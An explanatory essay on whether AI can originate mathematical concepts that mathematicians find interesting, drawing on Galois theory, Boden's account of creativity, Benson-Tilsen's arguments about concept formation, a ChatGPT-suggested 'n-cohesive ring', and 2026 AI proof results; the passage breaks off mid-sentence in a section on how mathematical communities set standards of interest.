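# Is inventing mathematics that people find interesting a hard limit on AI, or is the standard a human bias?

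## Solving problems, inventing concepts and what "interesting" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It is less clear whether they can invent mathematics, meaning come up with ideas that mathematicians consider worth having. Some people think that AI can master rule-bound work, such as proving a claim somebody else has stated, but cannot originate the concepts behind such claims. Others reply that people judge what is "interesting" by their own tastes, so a machine whose work fails to interest them may lack only their approval. A third view is that mathematics is interesting because of real features it has, which machines might detect as well as people do. A fourth is that mathematics exists to give people understanding, so a human standard is the correct one.

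The AI proofs of 2026 made the question more precise but did not settle it. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, describes them as work within a relatively fixed conceptual framework, towards a fixed objective. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and which definitions to write down, and these choices change the framework. Gangloff thinks AI models do not yet explore in this way.

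### Solving an equation and inventing the group

An *axiom* is a statement that mathematicians take as a starting point. A *proof* is a chain of deductions from axioms, or from results already proved, to a new statement, which is then called a *theorem*. A *conjecture* is an unproved statement that somebody believes. A *formal proof* spells out every deduction in a language that a computer can check. Lean is a widely used program for checking formal proofs, and Mathlib is its shared library of formalized mathematics.

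A *definition* introduces a *concept*, an object or property such as "prime" or "group" that mathematicians can then use in many theorems. It does not claim that anything is true. A *framework* is a connected set of concepts and results that changes which questions people ask and how they answer them.

Rewriting the equation x² − 4x + 1 = 0 as (x − 2)² = 3 gives two solutions, or roots: 2 + √3 and 2 − √3. This is a simple example of problem solving, since somebody supplies the equation, the method is familiar, and anyone can check the answer. The roots are also "in radicals", meaning they can be written using only whole numbers, the four operations of arithmetic, and square roots, cube roots and so on. Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century found general formulas of this type for equations whose highest power is x³ or x⁴. Nobody found one for x⁵, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel published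 a proof that no general formula exists.

Yet some equations of degree five, such as x⁵ − 2 = 0, do have solutions in radicals, while others, such as x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, do not. Évariste Galois found the reason around 1830 by studying how the roots can be rearranged. For example, the roots A and B of x² − 4x + 1 = 0 satisfy A + B = 4 and AB = 1, and both relations stay true if A and B trade places. The relation A − B = 2√3 does not stay true, but it doesn't count in Galois's method because √3 is not a ratio of whole numbers. The rearrangements that preserve every relation with rational coefficients form what mathematicians now call the Galois group of the equation. Under Camille Jordan's definition from an 1869 paper, reproduced on the Groupprops wiki page *Historical definitions of group*, a collection of rearrangements is a group if carrying out any two of them in succession gives another member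 of the collection.

The group is linked to radicals because extracting a root can shrink it. Once √3 is available, the relation A − B = 2√3 now counts, and swapping A and B breaks it, so the group shrinks from two members to one. Roughly speaking, each extraction of a root removes a layer from the group, and that layer always has the simple structure of a cycle. An equation therefore has a solution in radicals exactly when its group can be broken down completely into such layers. The group of x⁵ − 2 = 0 has 20 members and can be broken down this way. The group of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 contains all 120 rearrangements of its five roots. Removing one layer leaves 60 members, which cannot be broken down any further, so the equation has no solution in radicals.

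Abel had already answered the question that algebraists inherited, but Galois's concept of a group explained which equations have solutions in radicals and why. It also changed algebra itself. Brunk's *The development of Galois theory* notes that 200 years ago algebraists were primarily concerned with solving equations, whereas modern algebra studies abstract structures. In 1872 Felix Klein proposed classifying geometries by their groups, a use unrelated to quintic equations. In the dispute over AI, *originating* a concept means introducing it when nobody has supplied the problem or the definition. Galois's work doesn't fit this perfectly, since the problem of solving equations was old, but nobody had supplied the definition of a group.

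Concepts also make mathematics much shorter to write. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) took entries in Mathlib and repeatedly replaced defined terms with their definitions until only primitive symbols remained. The longest entry came to roughly 10¹⁰⁴ symbols, so nobody could state that result, let alone prove it, without the intermediate definitions.

### Why truth is not enough

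A computer can produce true statements endlessly and without insight by starting from the axioms and applying the rules of deduction in every possible way. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, treat everything that such a process could reach as a single structure and ask how fast it grows. Their silliest case, as they describe it, uses only the word "and". Joining k true statements in pairs ("7 is prime and 2 + 2 = 4") gives about k² truths, pairing those gives about k⁴, and after j rounds there are about k raised to the power 2ʲ. Ten starting statements thus yield about 10³² truths in five rounds, none of which adds anything to the original ten.

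Definitions are just as easy to produce. Anybody can define a "plinth number" as a whole number that leaves remainder 3 on division by 17 and whose digits add up to a prime. Many theorems could be proved about plinth numbers, but it is hard to imagine anyone finding them interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes building a theory as a search through a vast space of mathematical objects, most of which are not meaningful or worth studying. Aksenov and colleagues similarly describe the mathematics that people discover and value as a vanishingly small part of all valid deductions.

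The choice must therefore depend on something other than truth. This is usually called *interestingness*, the quality for which people single out a result or a concept as worth attention. Even an unproven statement can have it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has held mathematicians' interest for more than two centuries. Truth is even less help in judging frameworks, because a framework is neither correct nor incorrect. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), the only test of a framework is whether it arises naturally in several branches of mathematics and other mathematicians build it into their own work. The concept of a group passed that test, though it took decades.

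Barkeshli and colleagues include this in their criteria for a machine that discovers mathematics on its own. The machine must propose new definitions as well as new theorems, and pick out a small number of its proposals as particularly interesting. Only those count as its discoveries. The hard part is specifying how the machine should choose them.

### Kinds of novelty

Arguments about whether AI has produced anything "new" often conflate different kinds of novelty. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. She calls an idea *psychologically* creative if it is new to the person who has it, and *historically* creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. A student who arrived at the concept of a group unaided would be creative only in the psychological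 sense. Boden still considers that sense the one that matters for understanding how minds work, because the puzzle is how anyone reaches a thought they have never had.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes nearly the same distinction in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. A mind gains an idea "originarily" if it comes to understand the idea by itself rather than by copying it, even if others had the idea earlier. Benson-Tilsen treats the question of whether AI is approaching general intelligence as a question about this ability. The distinction is hard to apply to a language model because the model has trained on a great deal of existing mathematics, so when it produces an old idea, rediscovery and copying look alike from outside. Producing a historically new idea is safer evidence of the ability, although a mind could have the ability without doing so.

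Boden's other distinction concerns how new ideas come about. As Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, sets it out, there are three ways:

- *Combining* joins familiar ideas that people had not linked before, as in William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump.
- *Exploring* moves through an accepted style of thinking, a "conceptual space" with its own rules, to find out what it contains.
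- *Transforming* changes one or more of the rules, so that ideas become possible which were not possible before. Chemists once assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, and a whole branch of chemistry followed.

The history of equations can be sorted in the same way. Finding the formula for equations in x⁴ was exploration. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's 1770 study of known formulas through rearrangements of the roots looks like combination. The concept of a group transformed the space, because algebraists could now study the structure of an equation's symmetries whether or not they wanted its roots. The sorting is not exact, because Boden concedes that exploration and transformation have no sharp boundary. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that was not possible before. Whether a change is superficial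 or fundamental is a matter of judgment, and mathematicians may disagree.

The BACON programs, which researchers developed from the 1970s on, show why the distinction matters. They recovered Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from experimental data, but their designers had primed them to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first. Boden accepts the objection that the historical scientists' real breakthrough was to ask whether mathematics describes such events at all.

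*A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, a 2026 post, raises a similar doubt about current systems. It reports that when a language model's argument looks clever, closer inspection often turns up precedents, and concludes that it is still "just about possible" to regard the models as merely assembling existing knowledge. In Boden's terms that would be combination, which is a form of creativity. Boden estimates that the vast majority of what creative professional scientists and artists do is exploration, and that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring spaces that rare moments of transformation had created. A system that never transforms anything could therefore be a very good mathematician by ordinary standards, and the dispute is about the rare moments of transformation.

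We also can't always tell from a result how somebody reached it. Duede, in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, gives the example of summing the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on all make 101, and that there are 50 such pairs, so the answer is 5050. A one-line computer program gets the same answer by adding the numbers in order, without using any of that structure. Inferring the process from the product is probably safer for a new concept than for a number, because blind search is unlikely to find a good concept, but the inference could still be wrong.

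### Two meanings of "limit" and two of "bias"

A *hard limit* is an ability that AI cannot gain, where "cannot" can mean two things. The first is that gaining the ability is impossible in principle, for any machine anyone could build. The traditional argument for this is that a computer does only what its program tells it to do. Boden accepts that premise but argues that it doesn't settle the question, because a program can contain rules for changing its own rules. Some critics answer that such changes never produce a fundamentally new capacity, such as a new sense organ. Boden's counterexample is an experiment at the University of Sussex, in which a team used random variation and selection to evolve electronic oscillators and found that one circuit had become a primitive radio receiver, picking up signals from a nearby computer monitor. This is far from inventing the mathematical concept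 of a group, but it is evidence against the claim that a fundamentally new capacity can never arise this way.

"Cannot" may also mean *out of reach of present methods*. François Charton, an engineer at the AI company AxiomMath, told Physics World in May 2026 that "theory building is completely out of reach right now", and expected breakthroughs to depend on mathematicians for some time. This claim is about current systems, so the next generation could overturn it. One clear success would refute both this claim and the claim of impossibility in principle. Repeated failures by the best current systems support the first claim but do little to support the second, which needs an argument about what machines are.

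"Bias" is also ambiguous. *Origin bias* means judging the same work differently because you believe a machine produced it. Boden describes people who would deny that a computer was really creative even if it wrote theories as ground-breaking as Einstein's. Some would argue, for instance, that the machine is not conscious or that the credit belongs to the programmer, but these reasons concern the author and don't change how interesting the theory is.

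A *parochial standard* is one that judges apply fairly to everybody but that reflects human minds or one community's habits. Boden points out that whether a scientific finding counts as interesting depends on the other theories of the day and on social questions such as its medical value. Galois faced something like this. The French Academy of Sciences rejected his memoir in 1831, partly because it was too sketchy and partly because it stated its condition in terms of an equation's roots instead of its coefficients, the form readers expected. According to MacTutor's *The development of group theory*, Joseph Serret published an important study of the work even after it appeared in print without seeing the significance of the group concept. Good judges therefore missed one of the central ideas of modern algebra even though it came from a human. But the same community recognized the idea's importance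 within a few decades, so its standard did not rule the idea out.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case for a hard limit runs as follows:

1. Mathematics needs interesting new concepts and frameworks, and not only proofs of given statements.
2. Mathematicians' judgement of what is interesting is a sound standard for such work, so failing it is a real shortcoming.
3. AI systems have not originated concepts or frameworks that meet this standard.
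4. The reason is that they lack an ability which they cannot gain, either in principle or with present methods.

Conclusion: inventing interesting mathematics is a hard limit on AI, in whichever sense premise 4 intends.

| Position | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lacks the ability to originate concepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Interesting" is a human and social standard | Can accept | Denies | Can accept | Denies |
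| Interest tracks real features of mathematics | Accepts | Accepts | Leaves to the evidence | Denies "in principle"; leaves "present methods" open |
| Human understanding is the purpose of mathematics | Accepts | Accepts | Leaves to the evidence | Leaves open |

The second position denies premise 4 because it denies premise 2: if the standard measures only human taste, failing to meet it doesn't show that an ability is missing. The last two positions both accept premise 2, but for incompatible reasons. If interest tracks real features, mathematicians' judgement is sound because it detects something that was there before anyone looked, and a machine could presumably learn to detect it too. If the purpose is understanding, their judgement is sound because it is humans who are meant to understand. On that view, a machine's concept might fall short only because nobody has made sense of it yet,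 which need not reflect a flaw in the machine.

Origin bias is a reason to doubt premise 3, since mathematicians who discount machine work may have overlooked concepts that already meet their own standard. The charge of parochialism is an objection to premise 2. If mathematicians judged new concepts without knowing where they came from and still found the machines' concepts dull, that would rule out origin bias as an explanation without weakening the charge of parochialism.

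## The argument that AI lacks the ability to originate concepts

Anyone who defends premise 4 of the case for a hard limit has to say which ability AI systems lack and why they cannot gain it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has tried to describe the missing ability in some detail, mainly in a 2023 essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, which he has since defended in exchanges with readers. The essay is about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. By AGI he means, roughly, a machine that can figure out how to figure things out, and he discusses mathematical concepts as a sign by which people could recognize that ability.

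### Fixed concepts and too much data

Benson-Tilsen's argument is about language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. He grants that these models have concepts and can combine them in new ways and use them to make new deductions. But he holds that the concepts are fixed and partial, and that a model doesn't reshape them when a new situation calls for it. A child who has learned to count and then meets fractions has to revise her idea of a number, since there is no longer a "next" number and multiplying can make things smaller. In his view, there is a limit to the new analogies a trained model can take up, and people can go well beyond it.

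The next step in the argument is that more training gives a model more concepts, but with poor *sample efficiency*, meaning that the model needs far more examples than a person does. The concepts it gains are mostly ones the data already contained. Children, by contrast, form the idea of a chair largely by themselves and then attach the word "chair" to it. Benson-Tilsen concludes that models lack most of what generates concepts in people, and that continual training by similar methods would not supply it.

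Benson-Tilsen argues that the models perform so well because developers optimize them for tasks that are short, have a clear score and come with many recorded examples of good performance. These are the tasks that models master first, and they include many by which people judge each other. Someone who speaks fluently about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, almost certainly has a feel for the objects involved and could recognize the same structure somewhere new, or predict what changes when one drops a property. Benson-Tilsen thinks this inference from fluent sentences to understanding is "broken" for language models. He also complains of a "missing update": impressive performance is a reason to think the models are surprisingly intelligent, but it is also a reason to think the performance needed less intelligence than people had assumed.

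Abram Demski, who debated Benson-Tilsen in July 2025 and expected AGI much sooner than Benson-Tilsen did, agreed that the models of that time needed a lot of data and were poor at novel tasks, but he doubted that either weakness was fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on roughly as much language as a human learner encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes over the data, these models have reached the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen replied that this is much worse than current models. Both points seem right. Models can be made to need less data, but neither of them could point to a leading model that didn't need a lot of it.

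Demski also cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, although no training text had stated it. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model had merely named elements it already had. He may well be right, since a short program consists of familiar parts, but the concept of a group also had familiar parts, namely rearrangements and the act of performing one after another. Another of Benson-Tilsen's critics holds that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that brilliant people just do this faster, with better building blocks and a more efficient search. If so, models differ from mathematicians in degree, and more of the same training might close the gap. Benson-Tilsen thinks the differences between brilliant and ordinary people are a poor guide here, because nearly every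 child has what matters.

His remaining argument is that training data leave out how mathematicians arrive at new ideas. Mathematicians publish finished results and rarely record the false starts and discarded combinations that led to them, so a model that learns from their texts is trained on the leaps without the process. This was a stronger point when models learned only from human text. Developers now also let a model attempt problems with checkable answers and then train it on the chains of reasoning that worked, and a model that learns this way makes false starts of its own. However, the method needs gradable answers, and there is no standard set of correct answers for new concepts.

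### How "algebraic" a problem is

On this account, an AI system could solve famous open problems and still lack the ability to originate concepts. Benson-Tilsen calls a problem, or part of one, *algebraic* if it can be solved with existing concepts. The other part of mathematics consists of inventing concepts to understand the material, then studying those concepts and inventing further ones to understand them. Galois's work contains both parts. Defining the group of an equation required a new concept, but given that definition, showing that the group of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 contains all 120 rearrangements of the roots is algebraic.

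How long a problem has been open is a poor guide to how algebraic it is. A conjecture may stay open for fifty years because it needs a new concept, because the calculation is long, or because nobody who knew the right technique looked at it. Benson-Tilsen therefore expected AI to do "very impressive things" on highly algebraic problems. After AI systems had begun to solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether this had changed his mind. He answered, "Very little / hard to evaluate". He said he had been careful never to predict that AI could not "do math research", because he considers that category too mixed to make predictions about.

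If people find out that a problem was algebraic only when a machine solves it, no solved problem can count against the theory. Benson-Tilsen partly concedes this, saying that he could be mistaken about how algebraic any given problem is and that someone with a better sense of mathematics could probably tell in advance. Until somebody does, "algebraicness" reasonably describes how AI might succeed without inventing concepts, but it is not evidence that AI has succeeded this way.

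### Why mathematical concepts are the marker

A prediction about concepts is less open to this kind of rescue. In comments under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a reader asked Benson-Tilsen for things that AGI could do but that AI would not do soon. He named three:

- come up, on its own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians;
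- do insightful science on its own;
- match the language models of the day after training on 300 times less data.

The first of these has since become his usual example. Some readers object that it describes the height of intellectual work, so failing at it is no great deficiency. Benson-Tilsen replied in August 2025 that he had not chosen it for its difficulty. He expects AI to fail for "some decades" at many more ordinary feats that draw on the same creativity, such as picking up a new knack or finding a way to make sense of a confusing situation. Nobody can turn these feats into a test without spoiling them, because once a feat is a standard task with clear feedback and many demonstrations, AI will probably learn it. Mathematics is different because part of a mathematician's job is to turn implicit ways of thinking into written definitions, and other mathematicians can see when those definitions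 are missing or dull. A manager or a programmer may also fail to form new concepts, but the failure is harder to see because their jobs don't require them to write such concepts down.

The word "many" matters too. A short program could print hundreds of definitions by taking properties from a list and putting them into one template, such as "a space in which all subsets with property A also have property B". Benson-Tilsen guesses that some of the results would be new and useful, but this wouldn't impress him. By contrast, he says it would be "pretty crazy" if a language model had been the first to find one of the standard notions of curvature.

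One critic objected that Benson-Tilsen's prediction puts too much weight on a "bespoke definition" of *interesting*. The critic argued that language models are already extremely creative by many ordinary definitions, and that the standard for interesting mathematics will rise as they improve. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the idea is hard to make precise, but answered that this is easier in mathematics than elsewhere, and that people rightly rely on judgements they cannot define, as when a court infers intent. *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (tsvibt, 2022), the earlier essay to which he refers critics, is by its own description a gesture at the idea of structure, made mainly by listing examples. This is a fair defence of using a vague word, but it does not show that mathematicians' use of the word measures ability, which premise 2 requires.

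Another critic observed that even very able people rarely have big insights, so it is odd to fault a machine for lacking them. Benson-Tilsen replied that people originate ideas "all the time, constantly" as children. Most of these ideas are not new to the world, but he thinks the same faculties, applied to harder and harder problems, occasionally produce one that is. Great concepts would then be rare among adults because others have already found so many. This is plausible, but it makes his case depend less on mathematics than on a comparison with children's learning, where the evidence about data is disputed.

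The same critic complained that people treat an ability as something a system either has or lacks. Demski similarly argued that current models are "a little bit creative, rather than zero creative", and that this creativity could grow. Benson-Tilsen now partly accepts this. He finds it plausible that AI will form some new concepts in an "impoverished / partial" fashion, though he would still be surprised if it formed large numbers of concepts as interesting and useful as human ones. He also allows that "a novel math concept that mathematicians then find interesting" may turn out to be a poor category, so that machines could produce some without coming much closer to general intelligence. This limits what a success would prove but doesn't affect the argument from failure, because a system with the full ability and a fair opportunity should still produce concepts.

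### The n-cohesive ring

The August 2025 exchange produced one possible example of an AI originating a concept. A commenter recalled that GPT-3, an early language model, had invented a "non-trivial, and somewhat interesting" concept nearly three years before. The source is a 2022 post, *Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math*, whose author has a background in commutative ring theory and got the definition from ChatGPT.

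A commutative *ring* is a collection of objects that one can add, subtract and multiply by familiar rules, where the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The ring Z/32 consists of the numbers 0 to 31, with arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that 31 + 1 = 0. Its *characteristic* is 32, the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0. A *unit* is an element that can be multiplied by some element of the ring to give 1. In Z/32, for example, 3 is a unit because 3 × 11 = 33 = 1. ChatGPT defined a commutative ring to be *n-cohesive* if, for every prime p that divides the characteristic, pⁿ divides the number of units. The units of Z/32 are the 16 odd numbers, and 16 = 2⁴, so Z/32 is 4-cohesive.

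It is easy to find out which of the rings Z/pᵏ, where p is a prime, satisfy the definition:

1. The characteristic is pᵏ, so p is the only prime to check.
2. An element is a unit exactly when p does not divide it. Of the pᵏ elements, pᵏ⁻¹ are multiples of p, which leaves pᵏ − pᵏ⁻¹ = pᵏ⁻¹(p − 1) units.
3. Since p cannot divide p − 1, the highest power of p that divides the number of units is pᵏ⁻¹.
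4. Hence pⁿ divides the number of units exactly when n is at most k − 1, which is to say when k is at least n + 1.

For instance, Z/27 has k = 3 and 18 units. It is 2-cohesive because 9 divides 18, but not 3-cohesive because 27 does not divide 18.

For these rings, "n-cohesive" means that k is at least n + 1. A standard formula nearly finds all the 5-cohesive cases among the whole numbers, a task the post's author thought would be "not completely trivial". For any m above 1, each prime p that divides m has a total equal to its exponent in m, minus 1, plus the number of times p divides q − 1, summed over the other primes q that divide m. The ring Z/m is n-cohesive when every one of these totals is at least n. Although 2 divides 18 only once, Z/18 is 1-cohesive, because the other prime is 3 and 3 − 1 adds another factor of 2. The question may be much harder in the more general number systems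 that number theorists study, and the author guesses that a strong result there could appear in a mid-tier journal.

Cohesiveness is already a better concept than a plinth number, because it relates two features of a ring that mathematicians study anyway, its characteristic and its units. The concept of a group did much more, because it gave the exact condition for solving equations in radicals, a question that nobody had asked in terms of groups. Cohesiveness would become similarly interesting if it turned out to settle a question posed without it, or if it shortened proofs that people already wanted. Among the whole numbers it seems to do neither, since the prime factorization of m already decides which rings Z/m qualify. Nobody in the 2025 exchange offered a use for it elsewhere.

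It is also unclear how much of the concept was ChatGPT's. The author asked several times for a new idea and got well-known ones back. Only a request for a "fictional" concept worked. ChatGPT first chose a name that number theory already uses for something else, and it added a restatement that was not equivalent to the definition. It then claimed that all 32 elements of Z/32 were units and, when corrected, that 2⁵ divides 16. The author recognized which answer was worth keeping and steered the model to a correct example. ChatGPT seems to have prompted a mathematician's judgement more than it originated a concept, although the definition was apparently new.

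In the 2025 exchange, one participant suspected a fluke. Another thought that if such a weak model could produce a fluke like that, later models should produce better ones more often. Someone responded by asking why, in that case, nobody had a better example from the previous year. This is a reasonable question, but people may not have been looking for examples.

The post's author also gave a 30% chance that by 2030 a decent pure mathematics journal would have published a correct proof written mainly by AI, and a less than 1% chance that one would have published a correct, original paper for which AI had chosen the topic and done all the writing. AI systems were settling long-open conjectures by mid-2026, so the mathematical part of the first forecast came true early. The second forecast is much closer to the question of origination, and those results are not evidence about it because people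 had chosen the conjectures.

### Three versions from 2026

Aschieri draws a similar distinction in *What Is Creativity?*, an essay from the summer of 2026. He had previously contrasted "mechanical" with "creative" intelligence, but after AI systems settled three famous conjectures, he decided that "mechanical" had become dismissive and renamed the two kinds *analytic* and *synthetic*. Analytic intelligence solves a problem with ideas already present in its premises, the desired conclusion or established techniques. Synthetic intelligence creates general concepts that are worth having in their own right. Aschieri thinks that leading AI models now have analytic intelligence in abundance, and that the three solutions confirm the distinction because none of them brought a general insight or a new technique.

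He adds a reason why training might not produce the second kind. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a model according to rewards for what it does, and in mathematics the reward is usually for solving a set problem. If a model spends 10,000 steps building a new system of definitions without solving anything, those steps get no reward. This difficulty is real, but it seems to apply only to some concepts. A method that rewards a whole successful attempt also rewards any definition that helped in it, so a model could learn to introduce concepts that are quickly useful. The concept of a group proved useful over decades and in several subjects, which no single attempt would have captured.

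Aschieri's own history of linear algebra makes his conclusion less certain. Leibniz and Cramer used arrays of coefficients to solve systems of equations. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Cayley, Sylvester and others were treating such an array, the matrix, as an object in its own right. Hermann Grassmann published a far more abstract theory in 1844, which people ignored for decades, and Giuseppe Peano turned it into the modern definition of a vector space in 1888. The development took about two centuries of small changes and did not depend on a single genius. If frameworks usually develop this way, a system that makes small changes well might produce one by making enough of them. Aschieri raises this objection himself. He notes that doctoral students train for years on set problems and have their first deep insights only when they get a long stretch of time, so models that run for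 weeks or months might do the same. He is unsure whether they can remember enough of what they learn along the way.

One of Aschieri's readers objected instead that if a new concept must owe nothing to the past, no human qualifies either, since Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture depended on Richard Hamilton's work. Aschieri does not ask for that much, as the linear algebra example shows. But the reader also asked who decides what counts as fundamentally new, and Aschieri does not answer that in his essay. Someone determined to do so could describe almost any new idea as a modification of known ones.

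*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes the argument that sounds most like a claim of impossibility. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from the philosopher Charles Peirce's three types of reasoning. Deduction applies a rule to a case and predicts the result. Induction infers a rule from cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and invents a case, or a new rule, that would explain it. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap to new premises.

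Zahavy's case study is Einstein's theory of general relativity. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration and its response to gravity are the same. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined an observer in free fall, who would feel no gravity, and made the equivalence of gravity and acceleration a premise. Zahavy finds it plausible that a modern language model could derive the theory from Einstein's premises, but not that it could have found those premises. He believes a machine might find them if it had a *world model*, a simulated environment in which it could act and observe the consequences.

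The limit therefore applies to one design, and Zahavy proposes a way round it. He supports the claim of a limit with a single historical case and an argument about missing physical experience, but did not test a model on making such leaps. He also says that his proposal is tailored to the physical sciences, and that in mathematics "the abstract landscape of formal systems" might take the place of the physical world. This qualification matters because a language model cannot feel itself fall, but it can write definitions, test them on examples and submit deductions to a proof checker. If formal systems do take that place, AI may already have the access to them that Zahavy thinks it lacks to the physical world.

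The mildest version of this argument is in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author. They sort AI's recent results into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and uses of existing techniques that experts did not know or had not thought to apply. Their example of the second kind is the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The counterexample uses algebraic number theory, and they think an expert in that field would probably have found it if they had looked, but had no reason to. They had not yet seen AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. They are confident that it someday will, and guess "sooner rather than later", because nobody planned AI's current abilities either.

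### From "has not" to "cannot"

| Source | What AI lacks | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2023 and 2025 | The means of generating and reshaping concepts | Present methods; he expects it to last decades |
| Zahavy, January 2026 | The leap to new premises | Language models without a world model |
| Aschieri, summer 2026 | Synthetic intelligence | Present systems; open whether it is fundamental |
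| *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, August 2026 | New conceptual frameworks | A present gap that will close |

None of these writers establishes a limit in principle, and most do not believe in one. Benson-Tilsen says that AGI must be feasible because evolution produced general intelligence, but he denies that developers have the necessary ideas. Premise 4 therefore has serious defenders only in its weaker sense, as a claim about present methods.

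Even the weaker claim goes beyond the evidence, which has been changing quickly. In July 2025 Demski reported that a model asked to prove a new theorem would typically give a plausible proof with a basic logical error, and that newer versions only made the errors harder to spot. In May 2026 OpenAI announced the unit distance result. By August, according to Willison (2026), OpenAI had solutions to ten problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Anyone who had concluded in 2025 that language models could not prove important new theorems would have been wrong within months. Benson-Tilsen had not drawn that conclusion, so these results do not refute his prediction. But his evidence included poor performance on truly novel tasks, and he can keep that item only by saying that the tasks AI has since mastered were not truly novel.

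Some claims about what AI has not done also depend on what the speaker counts as creativity. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that models "have not really succeeded in solving problems where creativity is required". Schneier and his co-author count choosing the right direction and spotting an unexpected connection as forms of creativity. The unit distance result has made Litt's statement out of date by their standard, but not by Aschieri's.

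The narrower claim, that AI had not built a new framework, was well supported in August 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who had reason to celebrate, as saying that the company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics". All four sources in the table date from August or earlier, so they cannot show whether the claim still holds.

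How strongly such an absence suggests an inability depends on how likely a new framework would have been if AI had the ability. For most of the 2026 results, it was probably not very likely. OpenAI set Astra to work on stated problems, and a system that can stop once it has a solution has little reason to develop a theory. AI systems had also been solving well-known open problems for only months, whereas forty-four years passed between Grassmann's book and Peano's definition. Aschieri proposes to wait until the end of 2027, and says that if AI is still solving hard problems by then without creating important concepts, "a fundamental limit will have been encountered". That result would be decent evidence of a limit on the methods in use, particularly if people had asked the systems for concepts and given them time, but it would not show that the limit was fundamental.

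Benson-Tilsen's argument has an advantage over a bare record of failures because it names a cause that people can check separately. If poor sample efficiency is a symptom of the missing ability, a model that matched today's systems on 300 times less data would undermine his case even if it had not invented any concepts. He adds that the smaller model must not learn from the internal activity of a larger one, since it would then benefit from what the larger one had extracted from the full amount of data.

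## The argument that "interesting" is a human and social standard

Benson-Tilsen's test asks whether mathematicians find a machine's concepts interesting, so it can be no better than their judgement. People distrust that judgement for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. The *social* argument is that communities of mathematicians decide what counts as interesting through the students they train, the papers their journals print and the problems they make famous. The *anthropocentric* argument is that human memory, perception and taste shape which concepts appeal to anyone. The social argument could also apply to a society of machines with its own fashions, while the anthropocentric argument would apply even to a mathematician who worked in complete isolation.

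### How a community decides what counts

According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), what counts as a significant question is "often a matter of taste". A community could pass on its taste through teaching and publishing. For example, a supervisor gives a student a problem, and the student learns the techniques for it. Years later the student edits a journal and favours papers that use similar techniques. Famous lists of problems can spread a taste more widely. In 1900 David Hilbert drew up a list of 23 problems, and solving one of them could make a mathematician's name. The attention also produced new methods and connections, which made some of the problems more interesting.

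In *What is Mathematics and What Should it Be?* (2017), Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, compares mathematics to a high school, with some fields popular and others treated as "slums". In *Opinion 196* (2026), he adds that mathematics has split into about 100 fiefdoms with a clear pecking order, and that most editors reject papers after a glance at the abstract or the author's name.

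Zeilberger's own examples are mixed. He and Drew Sills had strong evidence against a conjecture by the number theorist Hans Rademacher, but no rigorous disproof. One journal rejected their paper for that reason, another found it "too computational", and a third, *Experimental Mathematics*, found it "too experimental". This looks like prejudice against a type of work. Zeilberger and two colleagues also submitted a plan for proving a conjecture in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, with evidence that a large enough computer could carry it out. The editor would have accepted the paper under a more modest title, but they refused to change it. A year later they found a way to finish the proof on existing computers, and the far more prestigious *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted it. So the problem had been interesting enough, and the dispute was about whether they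 had a proof.

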